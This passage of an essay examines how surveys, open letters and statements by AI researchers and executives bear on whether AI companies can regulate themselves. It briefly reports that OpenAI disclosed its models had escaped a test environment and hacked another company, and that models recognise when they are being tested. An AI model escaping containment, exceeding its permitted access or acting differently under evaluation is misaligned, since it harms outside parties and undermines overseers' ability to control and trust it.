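The criticism of the questions is stronger, and Grace accepts part of it. The FAQ lists the unreliability of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. But Grace defends asking for them because people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and rough guesses are enough to refute that. The survey also covered other risks, so the complaint that it left no room for them is overstated. It asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with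 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme".

Much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results comes from wording. The UCL team asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% mentioned existential risk. AI Impacts asked for probabilities, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. A researcher may think there is a one in ten chance that AI destroys humanity and still name fraud or propaganda as the greatest worry, because it is already happening. The UCL result therefore suggests only that few researchers put existential risk first. The headline of an essay by Karanam, a member of the UCL team, goes further, answering the question of whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat with "Our survey suggests not".

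Likewise, the UCL respondents who did not name regulation as their main worry may still have been unhappy with the rules they had. A future survey would be better if it combined AI Impacts' recruitment methods with UCL's wider sampling frame and asked about each arrangement separately.

### What to check before citing a survey

1. When did people answer? AI Impacts' results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023.
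2. Who was on the list, and which researchers had no chance of being on it?
3. How many people did the organisers invite, and how many answers does the published percentage rest on?
4. How different would the non-respondents have to be to reverse the finding, and has anyone compared them with the respondents?
5. What were the exact question and the possible answers? Someone who wants both company rules and a law should have been able to say so.
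6. Does the percentage leave out people who were neutral or unsure?

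## Open letters and what their signatures show

An open letter shows how many people were willing to sign one text. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development, so plenty of insiders think such tools are worth having. The share who think so is unknown, because nobody counted the employees who declined to sign or never saw the letter.

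An open letter is like a survey that publishes only the yes answers. Surveys with low response rates also leave out many people's views, but they include some no answers. A letter also has only one question, which the organisers worded in the hope that people would agree.

Few of the best-known letters about AI are mainly about who should write the rules, so the exact request matters a lot.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

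The March 2023 open letter, reposted in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), called on all AI labs to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* reports 31,810 signatures. Members of the public could sign on the letter's web page. If Aguirre's figure of more than 3,000 experts is about right, only around one signer in ten was an expert of any kind.

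The letter first called on companies to pause, which would have been self-regulation if they had all agreed. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter therefore supports the view that companies' existing rules were not enough and that governments should step in as a fallback. Someone who supported the pause but opposed the moratorium had to sign the whole letter or not sign at all.

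Two days after the repost, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), among other things, that the pause would not stop all AI research. It added that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. The same caution applies to any organiser's explanation of a letter, since people signed only the letter itself.

The extinction statement, released on May 30, 2023, is a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo counted over 350 signers that day. They were a more select group than the signers of the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, verified each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton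 and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others were philosophers, pandemic scientists and, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports, the pop singer Grimes.

The sentence mentions neither companies nor governments, so it supports none of the five propositions that people conflate when they say that companies can't regulate themselves. Someone who trusted Google DeepMind to deal with the danger alone could have signed it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the organisers kept it short because experts disagree about the details of the risks and what to do about them. He said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The organisers left policy out so that experts who disagreed about it could sign, which makes the statement particularly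 poor evidence that experts agree on a policy.

### The right to warn and California's SB 1047

In June 2024 a much smaller group addressed self-regulation directly in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues. Of the 13 signers, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and wrote that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this." They also doubted that all the companies would volunteer information about the risks of their systems.

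Yet the signers asked for more self-regulation. They wanted companies to promise four things:

- not to use contracts or the threat of lost pay to stop criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

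No law would enforce these promises. The signers evidently thought that companies' own rules were inadequate but that better ones were worth having, so it would be wrong to cite them as people who see no use in company rules.

Later that summer, four professors supported California's SB 1047 in the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against severe harms and protected employees who reported dangers. The professors cited the aircraft maker Boeing as an example of self-regulation with horrific results, and wrote that society "can't simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments to take adequate precautions". They also noted that the bill itself relied on companies to assess their own risks. The letter supports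 nearly everything critics of self-regulation argue, including distrust of the companies, but only four people signed it, one of them a law professor.

In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees argued in the *Whistleblower SB1047 letter* that the public needs accurate information and "not just voluntary disclosures from companies".

In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* puts the number of signers at 113 and cites the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 who worked for companies that opposed the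 bill.

The bill's opponents also had a letter, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which lists 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. Nine signers gave their title as professor, including Yann LeCun of New York University, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. Many others were founders, investors or staff of policy groups. They told Governor Gavin Newsom, "We are all for thoughtful regulation of AI," but said this bill did not meet that standard. Taken literally, this means the signers accepted government regulation but rejected this bill.

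Their comments varied more. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave open-source models alone. Another signer wrote that no special regulations were needed because existing laws already covered malicious use. Shivani Mitra, chief executive of the AI company Nous Research, opposed the bill partly out of distrust of large AI companies, calling it an attempt at regulatory capture by monopolies.

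Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

Five people on the veto letter gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer, compared with 37 on the letter supporting the bill. This difference mostly reflects whom each letter's organisers were looking for. Only current and former staff of frontier developers could sign the supporting letter, whereas anyone could sign the veto letter through an online form.

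### Pacing the Frontier

The statement of July 28, 2026, has by far the most signatures from people who work at AI companies. Its signers ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers fear that this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They also write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

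*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on GitHub on the first day, shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports a total of 1,324 by August 2. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, so not every signer is an AI researcher.

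The signers asked for neither an immediate slowdown nor a law, and the tools they want could serve a treaty, a national regulator or an agreement among companies. Of the five propositions, the statement best supports the one that companies' own rules are not enough, and only for the problem of slowing down under competition. The signers give governments a role in solving that problem but don't say whether governments should regulate.

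Seventy of the first-day signers left public comments, which differ sharply on this question. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone" and wants binding oversight now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who opposes regulatory capture and is wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology, gives a "conflicted endorsement". Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one.

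Some readers took the statement to say more than it did. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described it as a call for the US government to take the lead in building an international regulatory body. Surraco may hope for such a body, but the sentence that Schulman and Krisciunas also signed does not mention one.

### Letters defending open models and company limits

Four days before the pacing statement appeared, a group of companies published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They acknowledge that developers who release a model's weights lose control of it, but argue that open models let more people find and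 fix weaknesses. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicised the letter on X. Willison counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

This letter opposes one kind of government regulation but does not argue that companies should police themselves. The companies even want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the unlawful copying of closed models. The letter is also not evidence of what researchers think, because organisations signed it, not individuals. Google's signature represents a decision by its management, which may not reflect the views of the thousands of researchers who work there. Two campaigns against SB 1047 have the same limitation: a letter from over 140 companies, written by the investment firm Y Combinator and described in ITPro's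 *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, and AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed the pacing statement within a few days of each other, although the two may seem to come from opposing camps. A company or a person can consistently oppose a ban on publishing models and want tools for slowing the most advanced development.

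A letter from February 2026 is a better example of individual researchers siding with a company against a government. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI expressed solidarity with Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI to get them to accept those uses. The signers were defending a company's own rule that was stricter than the government wanted. They may also want a law with the same limits, but the letter doesn't show whether they do. Still, a researcher who has watched a government press companies to drop a safeguard has a reason to want companies to keep setting some of the rules themselves.

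### What share of a company's staff signed

Several people described the response to the pacing statement as a consensus. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) wrote of a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects, and Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, was glad to see "consensus across labs". Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces, divided the number of signers by the number of staff that LinkedIn showed for each company on the day of publication:

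| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic is the clearest case. (The Google figure is doubtful, because some of its signers work in units such as Google Cloud, and Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people.) Suppose everyone who signed agreed with the request. The share of Anthropic's staff who agree, *p*, then depends on *q*, the share of those in agreement who signed:

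*p* = 0.098 / *q*

Nobody knows *q*. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of supporters who signed (*q*) | Number of supporters | Share of Anthropic's staff (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 546 | 10% |
| Half | 1,092 | 20% |
| One in five | 2,730 | 49% |
| One in ten | 5,460 | 98% |

So the signatures are compatible with anything from 10% support to near-unanimity. If just over half supported the statement, slightly fewer than one in five supporters had signed it. That is quite possible, since the statement had been public for less than a day and the whole list grew by 17% over the next five days. But the organisers may already have reached most of the people who cared, in which case support might be 15% or 20%.

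LinkedIn's total counts all of Anthropic's employees, including salespeople and lawyers, but the dispute is about researchers. If half of the staff were researchers and all the signers were researchers, 20% of the researchers would have signed. The signers could be a majority of researchers only if Anthropic had fewer than 1,092 researchers, about a fifth of its workforce, and nearly all the signers were researchers. The list includes a recruiter, so not all of them were.

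Google DeepMind's headcount in 2024 is closer to a count of research staff, because the company mostly did research. It had about 2,600 employees that May, and 19 of them (0.7%) signed the letter supporting SB 1047. Support for the bill among employees could have been anywhere from 0.7% to almost 100%, because the signatures don't distinguish opponents from supporters who had never heard of the letter.

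The pacing statement is even weaker evidence of how many people at Anthropic want binding regulation than of how many agree with what the signers asked for. Surraco wants binding regulation, as do some colleagues who have said so elsewhere, but the other signers may prefer, like Schulman, to start voluntarily.

### When signing is costly

One could argue that employees risk a lot by signing, so a few names may stand for many silent supporters. This was a serious argument in 2024. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (The Markup, 2024) cites Vox's reporting that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or else forfeit stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI retreated after a public outcry. The right-to-warn letter came soon afterwards, and all four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Nanda was the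 only current employee of any company to sign by name.

A signature is strong evidence of a person's support when signing means contradicting their employer, as it did for the 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 while the company was lobbying against the bill. Their colleagues' silence is hardly evidence of anything, including opposition to the bill.

Treating silence as agreement would be just as wrong. Fear lowers *q*, but nobody can tell by how much, and employees who stayed silent out of fear can't be distinguished from those who thought the bill was bad.

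The reply is much weaker for the pacing statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and the company endorsed it. Anthropic also supported it, noting that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. For most employees of the two companies, signing probably carried little risk, and at Anthropic refusing may have been slightly awkward. An engineer there who thought slowing AI was a mistake had no opposing letter to sign and would have had to contradict Amodei in public to say so. Even so, 24% of the first day's signers withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may not have wanted strangers to find them online.

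Differences in how hard it was to sign also make it risky to compare companies. Anthropic's higher signing rate (9.8%, against 3.3% at OpenAI) could mean that its staff are more worried or that the organisers had more friends there.

### Vague letters and specific letters

Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to be vague, because each clause they add loses some people who accept the rest. Few people may be willing to sign a long list even if nearly everyone supports each item on it. If Hendrycks had listed 30 interventions, and each had been acceptable to 95% of experts independently of the others, only 21% would have accepted the whole list (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The real loss would be smaller, because people who like one safety measure tend to like others, and some sign despite a clause they dislike.

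The blogger thezvi, who supported the pacing statement but wanted stronger language, thought that its organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important signers, and that using the word "stop", for example, would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the development of superhuman AI extremely dangerous, complained that the statement's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate.

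People with quite different views could sign the resulting text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A more drastic statement, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It had over 50,000 signatures, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that almost none came from current staff of the leading developers. The table shows how many current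 employees signed each of four texts. The San Francisco Standard's figures for SB 1047 cover only companies that opposed the bill.

| Employer | Right to warn, June 2024 | For SB 1047, September 2024 | Superintelligence prohibition, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | Not reported | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 15 | 4 | 330 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 1 | 19 | 5 | 191 |
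| Meta | 0 | 3 | 0 | 62 |

The mildest request got by far the most signatures, but its mildness may not be the only reason. The companies had grown, two of them backed the last statement, and a week before it came out OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The number of signers also depends on how hard the organisers looked for them.

Factors other than specificity also deter people from supporting a proposal. More OpenAI employees backed SB 1047, a full bill with legal definitions and thresholds, than backed a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The bill would have added safety duties to the project that many of them had joined the company to work on, while a prohibition would end it.

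Even a fairly specific statement can be interpreted in different ways. Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, signed the superintelligence statement but said that it was not calling for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. At least one signer, then, should not be counted as a supporter of a permanent ban.

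### What a list of names can establish

A few verified signatures on an open letter are enough to refute a claim about all researchers, however many others didn't sign. The signatures of Amodei and two rival companies' chief scientists show that some insiders worry about the pace of AI. Likewise, the February 2026 letter refutes the claim that researchers never want companies to set their own limits.

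Letters can also show that experts disagree. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. In 2024, Bengio and Hinton asked California to adopt SB 1047, while LeCun asked for a veto. The letters don't show what share of leading AI researchers took each side.

Some letters also contain testimony, which can be more informative than the number of signatures. When the people who run AI companies sign a statement that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone, they are describing their own situation, which a survey of professors couldn't do. The statement is convenient for them because it excuses a company that keeps going, but they are also admitting that they may not keep their own rules about slowing down.

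## How to weigh a statement by a researcher or executive

Someone who accurately reports what they saw at an AI company can still be a poor guide to what governments should do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, could report what colleagues said privately about the dangers of AI. But a career spent training models is little preparation for judging whether a law would reduce those dangers.

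Five questions help in deciding what a statement supports:

1. What exactly did the speaker say, and about which proposal?
2. What does the speaker know at first hand?
3. Is the claim about the technology or about the design of rules?
4. What does the speaker gain or lose by saying it?
5. Did other people reach the same view independently?

The answers can't show how many researchers agree with the speaker, however good the speaker's reasons are.

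### Goldman on choosing between experts

A layperson often has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, without time to become an expert. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), an influential philosophy paper on this problem, lists five kinds of evidence that can help: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts on each side, other people's assessments of their competence (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

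Laypeople find arguments hard to use because they can't check many of the premises. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if people in the listener's position can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. For most people, "Language models can't learn to plan" is esoteric, while "The White House accord has no penalties" is exoteric because the accord is one page long and anyone can read it. Much of the dispute about self-regulation is exoteric, so a layperson is better placed to judge it than a dispute about how neural networks work.

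Listeners can also compare how the two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

Track records may be the best evidence because a statement that only experts can check now (esoteric) can become one that anyone can check later (exoteric). Goldman's example is an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to check on the day. The White House accord offers a similar test, since its signers are supposed to have external auditors by December 31, 2026. Anyone who predicted whether companies would keep their voluntary promises will then be able to compare that prediction with what happened.

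On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise even if everyone involved believed the results, because a researcher can choose a flattering comparison or a sponsor can choose which projects to fund.

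*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can use such evidence to reach better-justified judgments. That is a good reason to use the five questions to notice when someone has quoted an expert to support a claim the expert didn't make, or had no special knowledge of, rather than to pick the winner of a debate.

### When agreement adds evidence

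If a second expert agrees with the first, how much more should a listener believe them? Goldman's answer uses Bayes' theorem. Let *H* be a claim and X and Y two experts. Hearing X assert *H* multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(X asserts *H* | *H* is true) / P(X asserts *H* | *H* is false)

Hearing Y agree then multiplies the odds again, by

P(Y asserts *H* | X asserts *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y asserts *H* | X asserts *H*, and *H* is false)

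If Y believes whatever X says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if X is very reliable. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong, say 40% in each case.

Suppose a listener thinks *H* is 50% likely, and X would assert *H* with a probability of 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. Hearing X assert *H* raises the listener's probability to 67%. The table shows what Y's agreement adds in three invented cases.

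| How Y came to agree | Chance of agreeing if *H* is true | Chance of agreeing if *H* is false | Probability of *H* after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y follows X | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Y listens to X and sometimes objects | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| Y studied the question separately | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that Coxon's resignation post had over 150 million views within two days and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take it seriously. Neither fact makes the post more likely to be true. Crow's support would be evidence for Coxon's claims only if she would have been less likely to give it if they were false.

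Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be cautious about the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If several senior researchers who know their colleagues well all defer to the same person, their choice is some evidence that this person is reliable. It would still be a mistake simply to count how many experts hold a view, because experts in one field read the same papers, and those at one company also share managers and test results and eat lunch together.

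### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, describes three groups. The people who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain, because they have seen how the tests go wrong. People who are committed to the technology but didn't do this work are the most certain. People who are far from it, or committed to a rival, are the most uncertain. The middle group forms the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most.

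Something similar could happen with AI safety tests. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested, and think about it. An engineer who has watched this happen knows how little a passed test may prove. A sales director who reads only that the model passed will be more confident, and a campaigner who distrusts the company will dismiss the test.

In Pew's 2024 survey, experts at private firms had more confidence in companies than experts at universities did. This is consistent with the trough if most of the experts at firms use models that other people build, but several simpler explanations would also fit.

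The people closest to a technology aren't always the best judges of it. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than users to see the shortcomings of their own models. Lahsen also found it hard to distinguish producers of knowledge from users. The distinction is also hard to draw at AI companies, where engineers write code with the models they build.

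"Confidence in AI" can also mean confidence that AI systems are powerful or confidence that they are safe, and a person who has more of one may have less of the other. Coxon fears AI systems largely because they are powerful, while Yann LeCun thinks today's language models are too limited to threaten humanity.

### Toner and McCauley on OpenAI's board

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the board of OpenAI, whose non-profit structure was supposed to put its mission before profit. In November 2023 they and two other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives, so governments need to intervene. They also wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies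 and to avoid burdening smaller ones disproportionately, according to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*.

Toner and McCauley were unusually well placed to make this claim, because it is about an institution they had tried to make work. Toner studies AI policy, and neither she nor McCauley was known for research on AI methods. That hardly matters for a claim about boards, but it means the article isn't evidence of what AI researchers think. They also had a stake in the story, since losing to the profit motive reflects better on them than handling a dismissal badly. Because they went through the same events and wrote the article together, they count as little more than one witness.

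Two of OpenAI's later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine. They cited an outside law firm's review that found the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the episode was a breakdown of trust between a board and its chief executive, and is weaker evidence about whether a company can keep its safety rules.

The reply weakens the story but doesn't change its most useful part. Whatever their reasons, the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. This matters for the White House accord, whose final layer of control is a committee of each company's board. Still, this was one board at one company, and a board with better-prepared directors, or with employees who had less money at stake, might have won.

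### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a resignation post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but concluded that no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated industry slowdown.

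Coxon rejected reliance on each company's own restraint but left room for self-regulation through an industry agreement. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates the posts into Turkish, Coxon thought that recent warnings had made an agreement on pace among American labs more feasible, but was less hopeful about preventing a global race. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's posts don't show support for that bill.

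Forlini makes the best criticism of Coxon, which is that Coxon's post offered no documents, no example of leaders ignoring a warning, and no proposal for a law. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, added that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about the companies' practices. Coxon conceded part of this in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

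This is an argument from incentives, and an economist who studies competition might make it better than someone who has worked at Anthropic. Coxon's first-hand knowledge is of what people at these companies believe. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and voice their fears in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct on this point and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger has far more experience of the company's safety work than Coxon and was still employed there. But both worked at Anthropic, so they may reflect an opinion common within the company. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in August, adds a little more evidence because he worked at a different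 company. *To slow down or not?* in The Straits Times reports that Engels said nobody knows how to make AI safe enough to improve itself.

Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money. Axios reports that he quit two months before his shares would have vested, while the company was preparing for one of the largest stock market listings ever. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so he probably didn't write it to raise their value. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right about how competition will turn out.

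### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio made his case against relying on companies in the four professors' letter supporting California's SB 1047, which used Boeing as a warning.

A change of mind can be more informative than a long-held opinion, especially when new evidence seems to have prompted it and the new view is uncomfortable to hold. Bengio had spent decades developing neural networks and became publicly worried about catastrophic risks only in 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. He had to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. He now has some interest in people taking the risks seriously, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on donors, but he founded it after he changed his mind.

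But LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, saw the same progress and did not change his mind. The award doesn't make either of them an expert on regulation, so Bengio's argument about the design of rules has to be judged on its merits.

The Boeing example is awkward for both sides. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated Boeing while the company was building the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. But the FAA had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. The case is a good argument against letting companies check their own work, but it also shows that a powerful government agency can end up letting them do so.

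### The nuclear industry's institute

In September 2026, David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies copy the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies realised that a disaster at one could destroy public confidence in all of them, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants.

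Victor divides regulation into two jobs. The first, which the institute does, is learning about new risks and spreading that knowledge. The second is setting binding rules and punishing those who break them. He argues that self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry because the industry had the best experts, and that an inspector who doesn't know what to look for can be worse than none. This is a problem for anyone who wants a government agency to inspect AI companies next year.

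He discloses that he sits on the institute's advisory board, which gives him first-hand knowledge of the institute and a reason to think well of it. He also acknowledges that a scheme fails if a major company stays out, and that companies won't want to lend key engineers to an inspection team or expose their trade secrets.

The best reply is that the institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and can shut them down. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The nuclear model therefore shows that industry inspections can supplement government regulation, but not whether they can replace it. Victor accepts much of this. He writes that companies in self-regulating industries act partly because they fear harsher government rules,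 and that AI's biggest problem may be that the government has lost the ability to intervene credibly.

Competition further weakens the analogy. In 1979 most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities with local monopolies, so one utility could teach another to run a reactor safely without losing customers. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how it tests a new model, it may help a rival release its own model sooner.

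### Gavoor's case for self-regulation

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, defends self-regulation on different grounds in a paper that City Journal quotes at length. He argues that statutes change slowly and their technical definitions go out of date, so the law becomes obsolete sooner than the technology it covers. He adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, and that companies have a selfish reason to regulate themselves well because doing so makes government regulation less likely.

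Gavoor is speaking about his own field, and his point about slow legislatures is hard to dispute. The argument from self-interest is weaker. A company that writes rules to keep the government away needs rules that satisfy the government, which may be less than safety requires. It also loses much of its reason to obey them once the threat of legislation passes. City Journal strongly favors the plan but comes close to the critics' view when it describes the plan as nearly a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for the industry.

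City Journal's proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, and brokers can't ignore it. Under the proposal, Congress would give an AI equivalent similar enforcement powers. That would be co-regulation, so a researcher who likes the proposal and one who says companies can't regulate themselves might hold nearly the same view under different names.

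Neither Victor nor Gavoor is an AI researcher. Their arguments are relevant to whether industry-run oversight could work, but they aren't evidence that AI researchers favor it.

### Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun

Andrew Ng co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and the education company Coursera. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he argues that governments unsure of striking the right balance should first slow down and assess the situation. "Often, no regulation will be better than over-regulation," he writes. But unlike people who call the whole danger imaginary, he also says that there is a legitimate risk this time.

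Taken literally, Ng's sentence commits him to little, because supporters of regulation also oppose excessive rules. They disagree with him about which rules are excessive. His advice to wait is more contentious. The best reply is that waiting also has drawbacks, which may be serious if AI improves faster than governments can learn about it.

Ng also questions the labs' motives. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an August interview in which he said that a handful of large labs exaggerate the risks to get regulation that protects their market position. Coxon says almost the opposite, that executives play down their fears in public. Coxon is the better witness on this question because he worked at two of these companies until September and heard the private conversations, whereas Ng is judging from outside. Ng also has a commercial interest in light rules because, according to The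 AI Corner, he has just raised $100 million for LearnVector, a tutoring company.

Ng could still be right about the effect, because rules can protect large companies whether or not the executives who asked for them were frightened.

LeCun's recent statements are mostly about the technology. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Dario Amodei "deluded", according to the headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He thinks language models are a poor route to human-level AI because they learn from text instead of the physical world. He has also long argued that governments should regulate applications of AI but not research and development.

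The first view only partly supports the second. If LeCun is right about extinction, one argument for regulating development disappears, but others remain, because a model doesn't have to match human intelligence to break into a hospital's computers.

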